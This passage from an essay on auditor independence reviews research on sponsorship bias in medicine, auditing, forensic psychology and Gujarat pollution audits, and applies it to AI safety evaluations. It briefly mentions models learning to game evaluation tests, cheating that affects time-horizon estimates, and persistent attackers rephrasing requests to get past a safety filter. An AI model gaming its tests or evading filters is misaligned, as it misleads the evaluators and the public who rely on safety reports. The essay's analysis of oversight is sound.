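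If the identity argument is right, it limits what financial rules can achieve. Even if a neutral body chose the auditor and the developer stopped paying it, an audit team whose members all trained in the same laboratories as the builders and admire their work might still overlook what the builders overlook.

### The stake of the person who writes the rules

The same conflict affects people who prescribe safety practices, because whoever writes a test also decides what counts as failing it.

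A filter that blocks 99% of requests for help with a weapon would pass a standard that requires it to block at least 98%. The same filter would fail a standard that requires it to stop a persistent attacker most of the time, because the attacker can rephrase the request and try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who makes 200 attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). A careful auditor could therefore truthfully report that the filter passes or that it fails, depending on which standard they applied.

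A developer that writes the standard has an obvious reason to count single requests. It may not notice that it is making a choice, because single requests are easier to measure and the resulting number looks good.

A person who designed a safeguard has a stake in how it is judged. An adverse finding shows that their design was poor, that earlier assurances were wrong, and perhaps that a system already in use is dangerous. Romero's argument about replication also applies here. Designers tend to test for the failures they thought of while designing, which the safeguard already handles, so repeating their own tests adds less than having an outsider test it.

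This problem remains when an outsider writes the rules. An evaluator that has spent two years persuading developers to adopt its test has an interest in the test being good, and may be slow to admit that models have learned to game it. The same difficulty arises when evaluators review safety policies they helped design. There is therefore a case for separating the people who write a standard from the people who report whether a developer meets it, as well as from the developers themselves. The people who wrote the standard can still explain what a requirement is for, since they know this better than anyone.

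### Research with an interested sponsor

Medicine has the largest body of evidence on what happens when a producer pays to have its own product judged. Most clinical trial reports name their funders, so researchers can compare company-funded trials with the rest. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* counts hundreds of such comparisons since the mid-1990s.

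Andreas Lundh and four colleagues reviewed 75 papers on drugs and medical devices in Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017). They found that industry-sponsored studies reported that the sponsor's product worked more often than studies with other funding did, with a risk ratio of 1.27 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 60% of studies with other funding favoured the product, about 76% of industry-sponsored studies would. The ratio for favourable overall conclusions was 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51). Only four papers provided evidence on harms, and it was too imprecise to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

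Lundh and colleagues also compared the studies on the usual checks for poor method, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments properly, concealed the assignments in advance and followed patients to the end. Industry studies did no worse on any of these checks and did better on blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who received which treatment. Yet their conclusions matched their results less often (risk ratio 0.83, from six papers). An auditor using a checklist of good methods would have passed these studies and missed whatever made them more favourable.

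The pattern also appears in more recent work. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials that industry alone had funded, and in 80% of those with mixed funding. When only company employees analysed the data, 93% of results were favourable, against 87% of the others, a gap that could easily be chance. If outside analysts made any difference, it was a modest one, perhaps because by the time they saw the data somebody had already chosen the question and the design. (These were the most cited trials, and doctors may cite a trial because it found that a drug works, so the high percentages don't describe trials in general.)

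*Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 review articles on whether passive smoking harms health. Of the 39 that concluded it was harmless, 29 had authors with ties to the tobacco industry. After adjusting for the article's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, the odds of concluding "not harmful" were about 88 times higher if the author had such ties. That estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 16 to 477, but even the lower end is very large. None of the other factors, including peer review, made a detectable difference.

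The authors Barnes and Bero studied were interpreting published research available to everyone, not running their own trials. An auditor does something similar with a developer's records. Barnes and Bero counted an author as affiliated if they had taken money from the tobacco industry or taken part in activities it sponsored, so the study can't separate the effect of payment from the effect of belonging to a circle friendly to the industry.

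### How to tilt a result without fraud

According to Medical Xpress (2017), Lundh and colleagues think a sponsor can influence a study in several ways, including how it frames the question, designs and conducts the study, analyses the data, chooses which results to report and describes them. A sponsor can do most of this without reporting any false numbers.

The choice of comparator is one example. Suppose an old drug helps 60 patients in 100 at its full dose and 45 at half the dose, and a new drug helps 55. The new drug will tend to look worse in a trial against the full dose and better in a trial against the half dose. The company can report the second trial accurately and call its drug superior to the old one. An AI developer can similarly compare a new model with its own previous model and report that the new one is no more dangerous. That may be true, but it is reassuring only if the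 previous model was safe.

The choice of what to measure also matters. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examines 192 trials that compared statins, which lower cholesterol, with one another or with other drugs. All but three reported only surrogate outcomes, such as cholesterol levels, which stand in for outcomes patients care about, such as heart attacks. Of the articles, 49% favoured the drug under test and 15% favoured the comparator. Only 20 of the 95 trials that disclosed industry funding described the sponsor's role, so readers of the other 75 couldn't tell who had made the important choices. In 19 of the 20, the sponsor had supplied the drug, analysed data or helped to write the paper.

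A company's last opportunity to bias the evidence comes when it chooses which results to publish. It can run several trials and publish only the favourable ones, much as a developer could look for an auditor likely to give a favourable report. To detect selective reporting of a developer's own tests, an AI auditor would need a list of all the tests the developer ran, including those it abandoned.

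### Would the results differ without the sponsor?

The best objection to this literature is that nobody can assign sponsors to drugs at random. Companies fund trials they expect to succeed, and they often know a good deal about a drug before paying for a large trial. Government funders may prefer uncertain questions. If so, industry trials would produce more favourable results even if every researcher were impartial. Lundh and colleagues write that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, a stronger claim than their comparisons justify. They rate the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

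The objection works less well against two of the findings. If companies test better drugs, the studies they fund should have better results, but the conclusions should still match those results as often as in other studies. Lundh and colleagues found that they matched less often, although this rests on six papers and the confidence interval (0.70 to 0.98) only just excludes no difference. The objection also does not apply to the reviews of passive smoking, because they all assessed the same exposure.

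Readers get a biased set of reviews whether an industry buys opinions or funds people who already hold them. Some of the people tobacco companies funded may well have doubted the danger already, so that the money didn't change their minds, but the reviews were still biased as a set. The same goes for a developer that picks a sincere optimist as its auditor. The difference matters when choosing a remedy, because banning payments would not prevent this kind of selection, while taking the choice of auditor away from the developer would.

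The studies therefore can't show how much of the gap sponsors cause. But they give good reason to treat a sponsor's favourable result with more caution than an unconnected party's, and to doubt that checking standard methods can replace knowing who paid.

### Do evaluators and rivals judge any better?

Evaluators want attention, funding and perhaps a reputation for severity, and an alarming discovery about a famous model can bring all three. Romero considers the same possibility in science, where overturning a well-known result should in theory bring fame, but he finds that failed replications are hard to publish, so the incentive is weak. It is probably stronger in AI, where newspapers will report a frightening test result without checking whether anyone has repeated it.

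Researchers who study bias have interests of their own. Lisa Bero co-wrote both the Cochrane review and the study of passive smoking, and her long record of finding sponsorship bias gives her some interest in finding more. In the passive smoking study, the two people who scored the quality of the articles didn't know who had written them or what the study was trying to show. AI evaluators could take similar precautions, for instance by having someone score transcripts without knowing which company's model produced them.

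This objection is correct, and it means readers can't treat an evaluator's word as final, but separating evaluators from developers is still useful. A developer and a harsh evaluator tend to err in opposite directions, and readers who know this can learn from both. A developer's admission that its safeguard failed is credible because the developer had a strong incentive to stay quiet. Similarly, a clean report from an evaluator known for harshness is credible because that evaluator was inclined to find fault. Readers lose this second kind of evidence if the evaluator shares the developer's interests.

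Rival producers have the expertise and the motive to find fault with each other's work, as when Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, but their evaluations aren't necessarily careful. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* compares reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect people's weight. Three of the four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry had favourable results, against one of the 23 with no industry sponsor. Competing industries sponsored another four reviews, and three of these had a high risk of bias, the same proportion as among the reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry. These numbers are very small, but they don't suggest that competition makes people more rigorous.

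Rivals also share some interests. A sugar company gains if the public distrusts sweeteners, but two sweetener companies both lose. AI developers are more like the sweetener companies. A developer would gain from showing that a competitor's model is worse than its own, but not from showing that all frontier models have the same serious flaw. A developer that publishes a harsh report can also expect one in return. Cross-checking is useful for finding faults specific to one company, but it can't replace evaluation by someone who has no product to sell.

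The objection that producers know the weak points best is the hardest to answer, and science seems to support it. Scientific reviewers are producers too, with the same training as the people they review and often working on the same problems. Merton thought that science stays honest because the judges are fellow experts. But reviewers usually have no stake in the particular paper, so the example of science favours auditors who know how to build frontier AI systems but have no stake in the one they are examining. The builders of that system can still tell the auditors where to look, as long as they don't decide what the auditors conclude.

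But Bem's paper shows the limit of relying on peers. His reviewers had no apparent reason to want his result to be true. They approved the paper because he used methods that everyone in the field accepted. Auditors who were all former AI engineers could make the same kind of mistake about a developer's tests, even if none had worked for that developer.

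## Laboratory experiments on biased judgement

If the identity argument is right, a tie to one side can bias people who mean to be honest. An experimenter can test this by giving all participants the same information, assigning them to sides at random and asking for an honest judgement.

### Auditors and five sets of accounts

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors at a Big Four accounting firm five short cases that the accounting rules did not clearly settle. The auditors had five years' experience on average. In one case, a company paid $200 million for a failing football team that owed $12 million more than it owned, and recorded the $212 million difference as an asset. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor who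 might buy into the company.

Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor (p = 0.037). The gap between the two averages was about 0.37 times the standard deviation within each group. The auditors' valuations also favoured whoever had hired them, but this result is harder to interpret. The paper reports the difference as not significant, with a p-value of 0.081, but its test statistic implies a p-value of about 0.046, so one of the two numbers must be wrong.

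The auditors' tie to the client was very weak, because the client was hypothetical and they never had to justify their answers to it. They also had reasons to be strict. Their firm had recently hired them from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after a criminal conviction, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". However, the experiment had no neutral group, so some of the gap between the groups may have arisen because people working for an investor were too suspicious, not because the other group was lenient.

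Half the auditors worked out their own figures before judging the client's, and the rest did so afterwards. The order made no detectable difference to how well they resisted the client's view. This is weak evidence against the idea that an AI evaluator could protect its judgement by forming a view before reading the developer's safety report.

Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore had already argued in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (*Harvard Business Review*, 2002) that the main problem in auditing is unconscious bias rather than fraud. According to Accounting Today's *Paper's findings not new to profession*, their evidence came from 139 auditors who each read five cases. This is almost certainly the same experiment, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

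### Private judgements that people had a reason to get right

The auditors' answers can't show whether they believed what they wrote. For their second experiment, Moore and colleagues recruited 112 people, mostly young adults, and put them in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. Everyone read the same file on a company called E-Settle. The buyer and seller each valued the company, their agents endorsed or revised those values, and the buyer and seller then negotiated a price.

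The experimenters also asked each agent for a private valuation and told them to be as impartial as possible. Agents earned an extra $3 if this valuation came within $3 million of the $14 million chosen by eight professors of accounting and finance. The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million, a standardised difference of about 1.2. The two groups had differed by about $7 million in their public advice, so the gap was no smaller in private, even though the agents would have earned more by dropping it.

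The agents knew that their role had some influence on their valuations, but they underestimated how much. When Moore and colleagues asked them about its effect, their answers implied a gap of about $1 million between the two sides, when the real gap was $7.8 million. People who underestimate their own bias this badly can't correct for it, even if they are honest. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) explains how professionals get into this position with a theory it calls "moral seduction".

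If auditors don't notice their own bias, some remedies in the economic models will work less well. A larger penalty for suppressing a fault deters an auditor who knows about the fault and is deciding whether to report it. It has little effect on an auditor who sincerely believes the fault is minor, except perhaps to make them look harder.

Moore and colleagues also varied how they paid the agents. Some got a flat $9, some got a share of the result, and some depended on their buyer or seller to award them up to $10 of "future business" afterwards. The pay scheme had no detectable effect on private valuations, and they conclude that answering to a partisan mattered more than money. The experiment is too small to support this conclusion. With 56 agents, each combination of side and pay scheme had only about nine people, so a fairly large effect of pay could have gone unnoticed. The amounts were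 also only a few dollars.

In a third experiment, with another 112 people, every agent received a flat fee. Some agents never met the person they represented, some sat beside them and exchanged only paperwork, and some first spent a few minutes chatting about their home towns and hobbies. The sellers' agents again gave higher private valuations than the buyers' agents ($16.5 million against $11.3 million). The kind of contact made no significant difference, although agents who never met the person they represented favoured that person's side less (p = 0.11). A few minutes of small talk is a poor proxy for friendship, so this result is weak evidence about evaluators who spend months inside a company.

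Both results could also have another explanation, because the agents had seen their principal's figure and given public advice before they made their private valuation. They may have wanted to stay consistent with that advice, or the first number they saw may have influenced their valuation. In the second experiment, the agents' side still affected their valuations after Moore and colleagues controlled for the principal's figure, but that doesn't rule out a wish for consistency. The agents also had a more partisan job than most auditors, who aren't supposed to argue the client's case. The agents were more like an evaluator who helped to write a developer's safety policy, or publicly praised it, and later has to judge whether it works.

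### Experts who thought the case was real

Daniel Murrie and his colleagues tested experienced professionals who believed their work would affect real people. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), they recruited forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who assess offenders for the courts. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the researchers offered free training in two common risk assessments to clinicians who agreed to return a few weeks later and score case files for $100 each. Of the 118 who took the training, 108 came back.

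Each participant met a lawyer for about 15 minutes. He told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. They then scored files on sex offenders whom the state supposedly wanted to detain after their sentences. In fact everyone scored the same old cases with the names removed, and only four participants guessed this.

One assessment, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), runs from 0 to 40. On all three main cases, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution scored the offender about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest standardised difference in the study was 0.85. Murrie's team also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a trial might. In 29% of the pairs, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher. Ordinary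 disagreement between experts would produce a gap that large, in that direction, less than 3% of the time. Clinicians often treat 30 as the threshold for danger, so a six-point difference can change the conclusion.

This was an average effect, and not every expert gave biased scores, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. The size of the gap was unrelated to experience, specialism or attitudes to sex offenders. When the researchers later sent participants their scores, most still thought that other experts were the biased ones. Public employees suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones.

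The study also separates the effect of loyalty from that of selection, which the research on drug company sponsorship couldn't do. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains that lawyers in real trials look for experts who already lean their way. Murrie's team assigned experts to sides at random, so the three points show the effect of the assignment on people who hadn't been chosen for their views. A developer that picks a sympathetic evaluator could get both effects.

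The 15 minutes with the lawyer combined knowing who was paying, having a friendly talk about the case, and being on a team with an opponent, so the study can't show which mattered most. Experts may feel freer to favour their own side if they expect the other side to hire an expert too, because they assume the court will hear both views. An AI evaluator usually has no opponent. That might make it more careful, but if it does favour the developer, the public will have no rival report from which to judge how much.

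The second assessment, the Static-99, showed a smaller gap. Palo Alto University attributes the difference to the PCL-R's greater reliance on clinical judgement. This suggests that AI evaluators should fix the scoring rules before anyone sees the results. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted cheating, and a biased evaluator who could choose the rule afterwards might sincerely prefer the convenient one. However, fixed scoring rules would not prevent bias in deciding what to test.

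### Changing who chooses the auditor

In the experiments so far, nobody could replace a disappointing auditor with a more agreeable one. *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?* (Mayhew and Pike, 2004) let managers hire and fire auditors in some conditions and investors in others. The experiment also measured violations of independence directly, which is rarely possible outside a laboratory because only the auditor knows what the auditor saw. Auditors violated their independence less often when investors, rather than managers, hired and fired them.

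The economic models predict this. But the investors in such an experiment want the truth about the company, and it isn't obvious who would fill their role in AI. A developer's shareholders may gain from an early release and bear little of the harm if the model is dangerous, so letting them choose the auditor might achieve very little.

*Does regulator designation of auditors improve independence?* reports an experiment with 81 auditors in eastern China that varied whether a regulator had designated the auditor and how high the litigation risk was. Designation improved independence. However, the auditors were answering a survey and had no real client to lose, so they may have described how an auditor ought to behave. About a quarter of the people who received the survey didn't return it.

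These two studies concern the auditor's incentives, while the experiments on agents and forensic experts concern loyalty to a side. A new method of appointment could plausibly help with both problems, because it removes the threat of dismissal and may also change whom auditors think they are working for. Auditors in the five-case experiment became stricter when they were told in a single sentence that their client was an investor.

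### Can professional identity offset loyalty to a client?

*The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's dissertation on conflicts of interest, reviews work showing that people favour members of their own group even when the groups are trivial and their members have no conflicting interests.

An evaluator who works in a developer's office might come to identify with its staff, but pride in their own profession might counteract this. King (2002) and Bauer (2015) studied group affiliation and professional identity in auditing experiments. Sah (2019), who examined medicine and finance, argued that disclosing a conflict of interest makes advice less biased by reminding advisers of their professional duty to put clients first.

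Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, dispute Sah's interpretation. In some of her experiments, the medical advisers knew that the option they stood to gain from was worse for the patient, while the financial advisers could tell themselves that it might be better. The medical advisers may therefore have behaved better because they lacked an excuse, not because of medical norms. Cain and Banker accept that, in the versions that removed the excuse for both professions, disclosure reduced deliberate lying when the experimenters invoked medical norms. They deny that this is evidence about bias the adviser hasn't noticed.

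So a sense of professional duty can restrain people who know the honest answer, but Sah's experiments don't show that it corrects the kind of sincere error that Moore's agents made. A norm of "clients first" suits doctors, whose advice is meant to protect the patient, but it would make an auditor worse, because an auditor's client is usually the company under examination. AI evaluators would need a professional identity based on duty to the people who rely on their reports, and the field is too young for anyone to assume that it has one.

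### When disclosing a conflict makes advice worse

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) argued in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. Disclosure is the usual response to such conflicts, and is meant to let readers make allowances. In their experiment, which Cain's dissertation describes in detail, 147 students played either advisers or estimators. The advisers examined jars of coins closely and suggested values to the estimators, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Estimators earned more for accuracy. Some advisers also earned more when estimators were accurate, while others earned more when estimators guessed too high.

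On average, advisers with an undisclosed conflict of interest suggested values $3.32 above their own private estimates. When the estimators knew about the conflict, the advisers suggested values $7.10 above their private estimates. The estimators discounted the advice somewhat more after the disclosure, but not enough, and their average error rose from $5.14 to $6.69.

This experiment was flawed because people tend to underestimate the value of coins in a jar, so inflated advice sometimes brought estimators closer to the truth. The average guess after disclosure ($18.14) was almost exactly the average true value ($18.16), although individual guesses were further off. Cain and his colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four rounds, and the advisers had to write out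 the disclosure by hand. The averages below leave out a fourth condition, in which advisers disclosed that they had no conflict, because its results barely differed from those in the first column.

| | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $203,000 | $203,000 | $204,000 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $204,000 | $236,000 | $255,000 |
| Estimator's estimate | $203,000 | $221,000 | $230,000 |
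| Estimator's pay per house | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

The true prices averaged about $190,000. Disclosure led estimators to discount the advice by about $14,000 more, but the advice itself rose by about $19,000. The rise in the estimates could be due to chance, but disclosure reduced the estimators' pay by a statistically significant amount (p < 0.05).

In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examine two reasons why advisers give more biased advice after disclosing a conflict of interest. The strategic reason is that advisers exaggerate when they expect listeners to discount their advice. The moral reason is that advisers feel less guilty about misleading someone they have warned. Disclosure can also put pressure on the person receiving the advice. Cain and Banker cite experiments in which people followed advice they distrusted because refusing it would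 have looked like an accusation.

Readers may not be able to correct for bias by the right amount even when they try. In an unpublished experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered factual questions after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some read that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up, or down. These warnings had no significant effect, and the students' answers still moved towards the suggested number. Similarly, METR's disclosure about its own incentives is honest and worth having, but readers can't tell from it how many hours to add to the estimate.

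### Studies in which disclosure helped

Cain and Banker report that other studies have found disclosure to reduce bias under certain conditions. It did so in Church and Kuang (2009) when investors could punish bad advisers, and in Koch and Schmidt (2010) when advisers had a reputation to protect and investors learned the results. Both conditions are common outside the laboratory, so these results seriously challenge the view that disclosure generally does harm.

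Cain and Banker reply that the conditions in these experiments were unrealistically favourable. Advisers knew the narrow range in which the true answer lay, so advice outside it was plainly a lie. In Church and Kuang's experiment, an investor who chose to impose sanctions was certain to punish a bad adviser. Church and Kuang acknowledge that in real markets it is often hard to tell bias from bad luck. Advisers in the coin experiment could more easily claim to have made an honest mistake.

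Cain and Banker are right that experiments on detectable lying provide little evidence about unconscious bias, but Cain is defending his own earlier house experiment, which has the same limitation. In that experiment, advisers with a conflict of interest privately gave almost the same estimates as advisers without one, but told estimators much higher figures, so most of the exaggeration must have been deliberate.

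The comparison with E-Settle suggests that paying an evaluator and making the evaluator part of the team can harm judgement in different ways, and that a rule against one may not prevent the other. Paying house advisers for high estimates changed what they said but not what they privately thought, whereas representing a buyer or seller also changed agents' private valuations. The comparison is weak evidence, because the tasks were different and the house advisers had recent sale prices to work from.

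The dispute about disclosure matters for AI because evaluators' mistakes are so hard to detect that sanctions and reputation work poorly. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy studied coin-jar advisers who had reputations, and they suggest that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But a reader who can't check a safety report has little basis for choosing the more honest evaluator. Disclosure is still useful for deciding whom to hire or exclude, since a regulator can't remove an evaluator's tie to a developer without knowing about it.

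### From an hour in a laboratory to months in a company

Most of these experiments used brief tasks and small payments, so it is surprising that they found bias at all. A six-week placement might produce far more, since an evaluator's ties to a developer can include friendships and job prospects. But a longer engagement also gives the evaluator more evidence, and people have less room for biased judgement when the facts are clear. The auditors' cases and the PCL-R both left a lot to judgement, and Moore and colleagues chose their cases for that reason.

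Real auditors also face lawsuits and damage to their reputations. Moore and colleagues call the absence of any punishment for fraud perhaps the most serious limitation of their work. They note that King and others think such threats keep professionals honest, but doubt it themselves, because the pressure to please a client is immediate while the punishment is distant and unlikely. Laboratory work can't settle this, which is one reason the trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat, who had real fees and clients, is so valuable.

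The experiments establish that a tie can bias people who are trying to be accurate, and that such people tend to underestimate its influence. They don't show how large the bias would be in an AI audit or how much of it a team would catch. Murrie's experts worked alone, while an evaluation usually has several authors. A colleague might notice a lenient interpretation, or might share the same loyalty and agree with it.

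Researchers could adapt Murrie's design to AI evaluators at modest cost. They could give experienced evaluators the same transcripts of a model's ambiguous behaviour, tell one group that the developer had commissioned the work and another that a regulator had, and ask everyone to rate the danger. They could also tell a randomly chosen subset that the developer would decide whether to invite them back. A third group with no named client would show which side's ratings had shifted, which neither Murrie's team nor Moore's could determine.

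Finding enough evaluators might be difficult. A comparison of two groups needs about 45 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.85, the largest in Murrie's study. For an effect of 0.37, like the one on the auditors' approvals, it needs about 230. The field has a few dozen organisations, so researchers might have to include engineers and graduate students who have never evaluated a frontier model.

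## The field experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Working pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat could lose clients and be penalized for false reports, unlike most of the people in the laboratory experiments. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed how half the eligible factories in two regions got their audits, then measured the auditors' honesty and the factories' pollution.

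### The system before the trial

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered the state's more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each factory in the category studied chose and paid a private audit firm, which sent a team for about a day in each of three seasons to sample the factory's wastewater and chimney gases.

This system already had several safeguards against conflicts of interest. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no team could audit more than 15 factories a year, and a firm had to stop auditing a factory after three years. A firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

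The prices suggest that these rules achieved little. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the samples. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), the team's report for the trial's funder, adds that many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their audit business because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit.

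### Four changes at once

The researchers randomly put half of 633 factories that looked eligible into a new system. They then collected more details and dropped ineligible factories from both groups by the same criteria, leaving 233 in the new system and 240 in the old. The two groups were similar, although fewer factories in the new system had bag filters, which reduce air pollution.

The new system changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges, which never competed for these audits, back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings by arriving unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measuring the same pollutants in the same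 places. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not the dates.

The researchers made the fourth change in the second year, tying auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

The back-checks tested the auditors rather than the factories. The Board received only summaries of each auditor's accuracy, which didn't contain enough information for it to punish a particular factory. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked factories in the old system, without warning the auditors or telling the Board the results.

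### What the auditors reported

A factory's emissions vary from day to day, so one mismatch doesn't prove that an auditor lied. But honest errors should be too high about as often as too low, and the researchers compared more than 1,100 pairs of readings. The shares below follow from Duflo and colleagues' estimates for all pollutants. "Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| Share of readings | Old system | New system |
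|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Just under the limit, according to auditors | 37% | 18% |
| Just under the limit, according to back-checks | 10% | 9% |

In the old system, auditors overstated compliance by about 29 percentage points. The new system reduced this by 23 points, or about 80%. Auditors in the old system reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, while the back-checks showed that 59% did.

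The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, but the back-check readings did not. If the cluster had come from factories saving money by cleaning up only as much as the law required, the back-checks would have shown it too. Auditors even reported some very clean factories as only just compliant, presumably because inventing an unremarkable number was cheaper than taking a measurement.

Auditors also considered their clients' interests. An earlier draft, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2012), found that auditors in the old system gave more false passes for the pollutants the Board cited most often. The new system weakened this pattern but didn't end it. For particles, 39% of the auditors' readings in the new system were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

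### The same firms under two systems

The new system might have produced better reports only because it attracted more honest auditors. The researchers could test this because some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second.

Across all firms, auditors in the new system were 15 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports in the new system with its own reports in the old one, the difference was 18 points. So firms that certified factories too readily in the old system were stricter in the new one during the same period. This makes it unlikely that the higher fees improved the reports by paying for better equipment or staff, since a firm could have used those at all its factories.

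The evidence is less certain when the comparison controls for each factory's true pollution. With this control, the new system raised auditors' readings by an estimated 0.21 standard deviations across all audit firms and 0.15 within firms, but the latter could be due to chance (p = 0.12). An audit firm might also have sent its more careful teams to the factories where it expected back-checks, though this would still be a response to the new system.

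The trial shows that changing how auditors are paid and supervised can stop a great deal of deliberate falsification, but it is much weaker evidence about the unconscious bias in Moore's and Murrie's experiments. An auditor who invents a reading knows that they haven't measured anything. The auditors also spent only about three days a year at each factory, so they had little time to make friends there or come to think like the staff. The trial therefore doesn't show that the same changes would correct an evaluator who sincerely believes a developer's model is safer than it is.

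### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at 408 of the factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system than under the old. Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Duflo and colleagues report that biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, averaged about 300 milligrams per litre under the old system and 150 under the new.

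Almost all the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 points, which could be due to chance. The likely reason is that factories only slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. According to the 2012 draft, the Board threatened closure or cut off the power for fewer than 10% of violations less than one and a half times the limit, but for over 70% of those more than ten times the limit.

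A few extremely dirty factories in the old system also account for part of the estimated effect. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the fall in pollution shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue against capping, because other samples from the same factories were also very high.

The new system was fairly cheap. The funder's report puts the extra cost at about $400 per factory per year for proper audits and $180 for back-checks. It values the reduction in pollution at $7,275 per factory, based on what China and Colombia charged polluters. However, the report describes these estimates as tentative and cannot rule out that the reform had no net benefit. A later summary of the trial, also titled *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, says the Gujarat government officially adopted the reforms in January 2015.

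### Which of the changes mattered?

The trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from taking the choice of auditor away from the factory, because every factory in the new system got all the changes at once and the sample was too small to test each one separately. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some of the changes would work alone. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win auditors business, and back-checks would have to counteract that incentive. If the researchers had assigned auditors but left the fee below the cost of an audit, the auditors might still have skipped the measurements. And without back-checks, a factory could have paid its assigned auditor in secret.

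Of the reform's parts, pay for accuracy has the best evidence about its separate effect, because it started a year after the others. Auditors in the new system reported higher pollution than those in the old system from the beginning, when their pay was flat and the researchers had announced no penalty for inaccuracy. Their readings fell during the first year, probably because factories were cleaning up. When accuracy pay began at the start of the second year, the readings rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend and to the old system.

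This suggests that paying for accuracy helped, but at the same time the researchers reassigned auditors, more firms joined, and each auditor learned how the researchers had scored its first-year readings. Another test in the 2012 draft suggests the opposite. By the same method, the share of readings that auditors reported as within the limit rose by about 7 points when accuracy pay began, though more honest reporting should have lowered it. The researchers thought their adjustment for trends worked badly for this measure. They may be right, but that is a reason not to rely heavily on the jump.

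The trial also produced some tentative evidence about the effect of back-checks. Near its end, audit firms that had recently been back-checked reported more accurately at factories in the old system, where back-checks were new, but not at factories in the new system, where they had gone on for nearly two years. The firms may have realised that the colleges could now check any factory.

Higher pay alone probably explains little. The researchers estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per audit, but the new fee was only 21,000 rupees above the old average. Many auditors would have made more money by taking the higher fee and inventing the readings as before.

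### More inspections did less than expected

The same researchers ran another trial in Gujarat at the same time, in which the regulator made extra visits to factories that the researchers chose at random. Recently retired staff of the regulator carried out these visits. In preliminary results, Duflo and colleagues report that the 481 chosen factories received an average of 3.14 inspections a year, compared with 1.39 for another 480. The regulator cited the first group for violations more than twice as often and sent it more closure warnings, but didn't impose significantly more of the costly penalties. Pollution was 0.10 standard deviations lower in the first group, a difference that could be due to chance.

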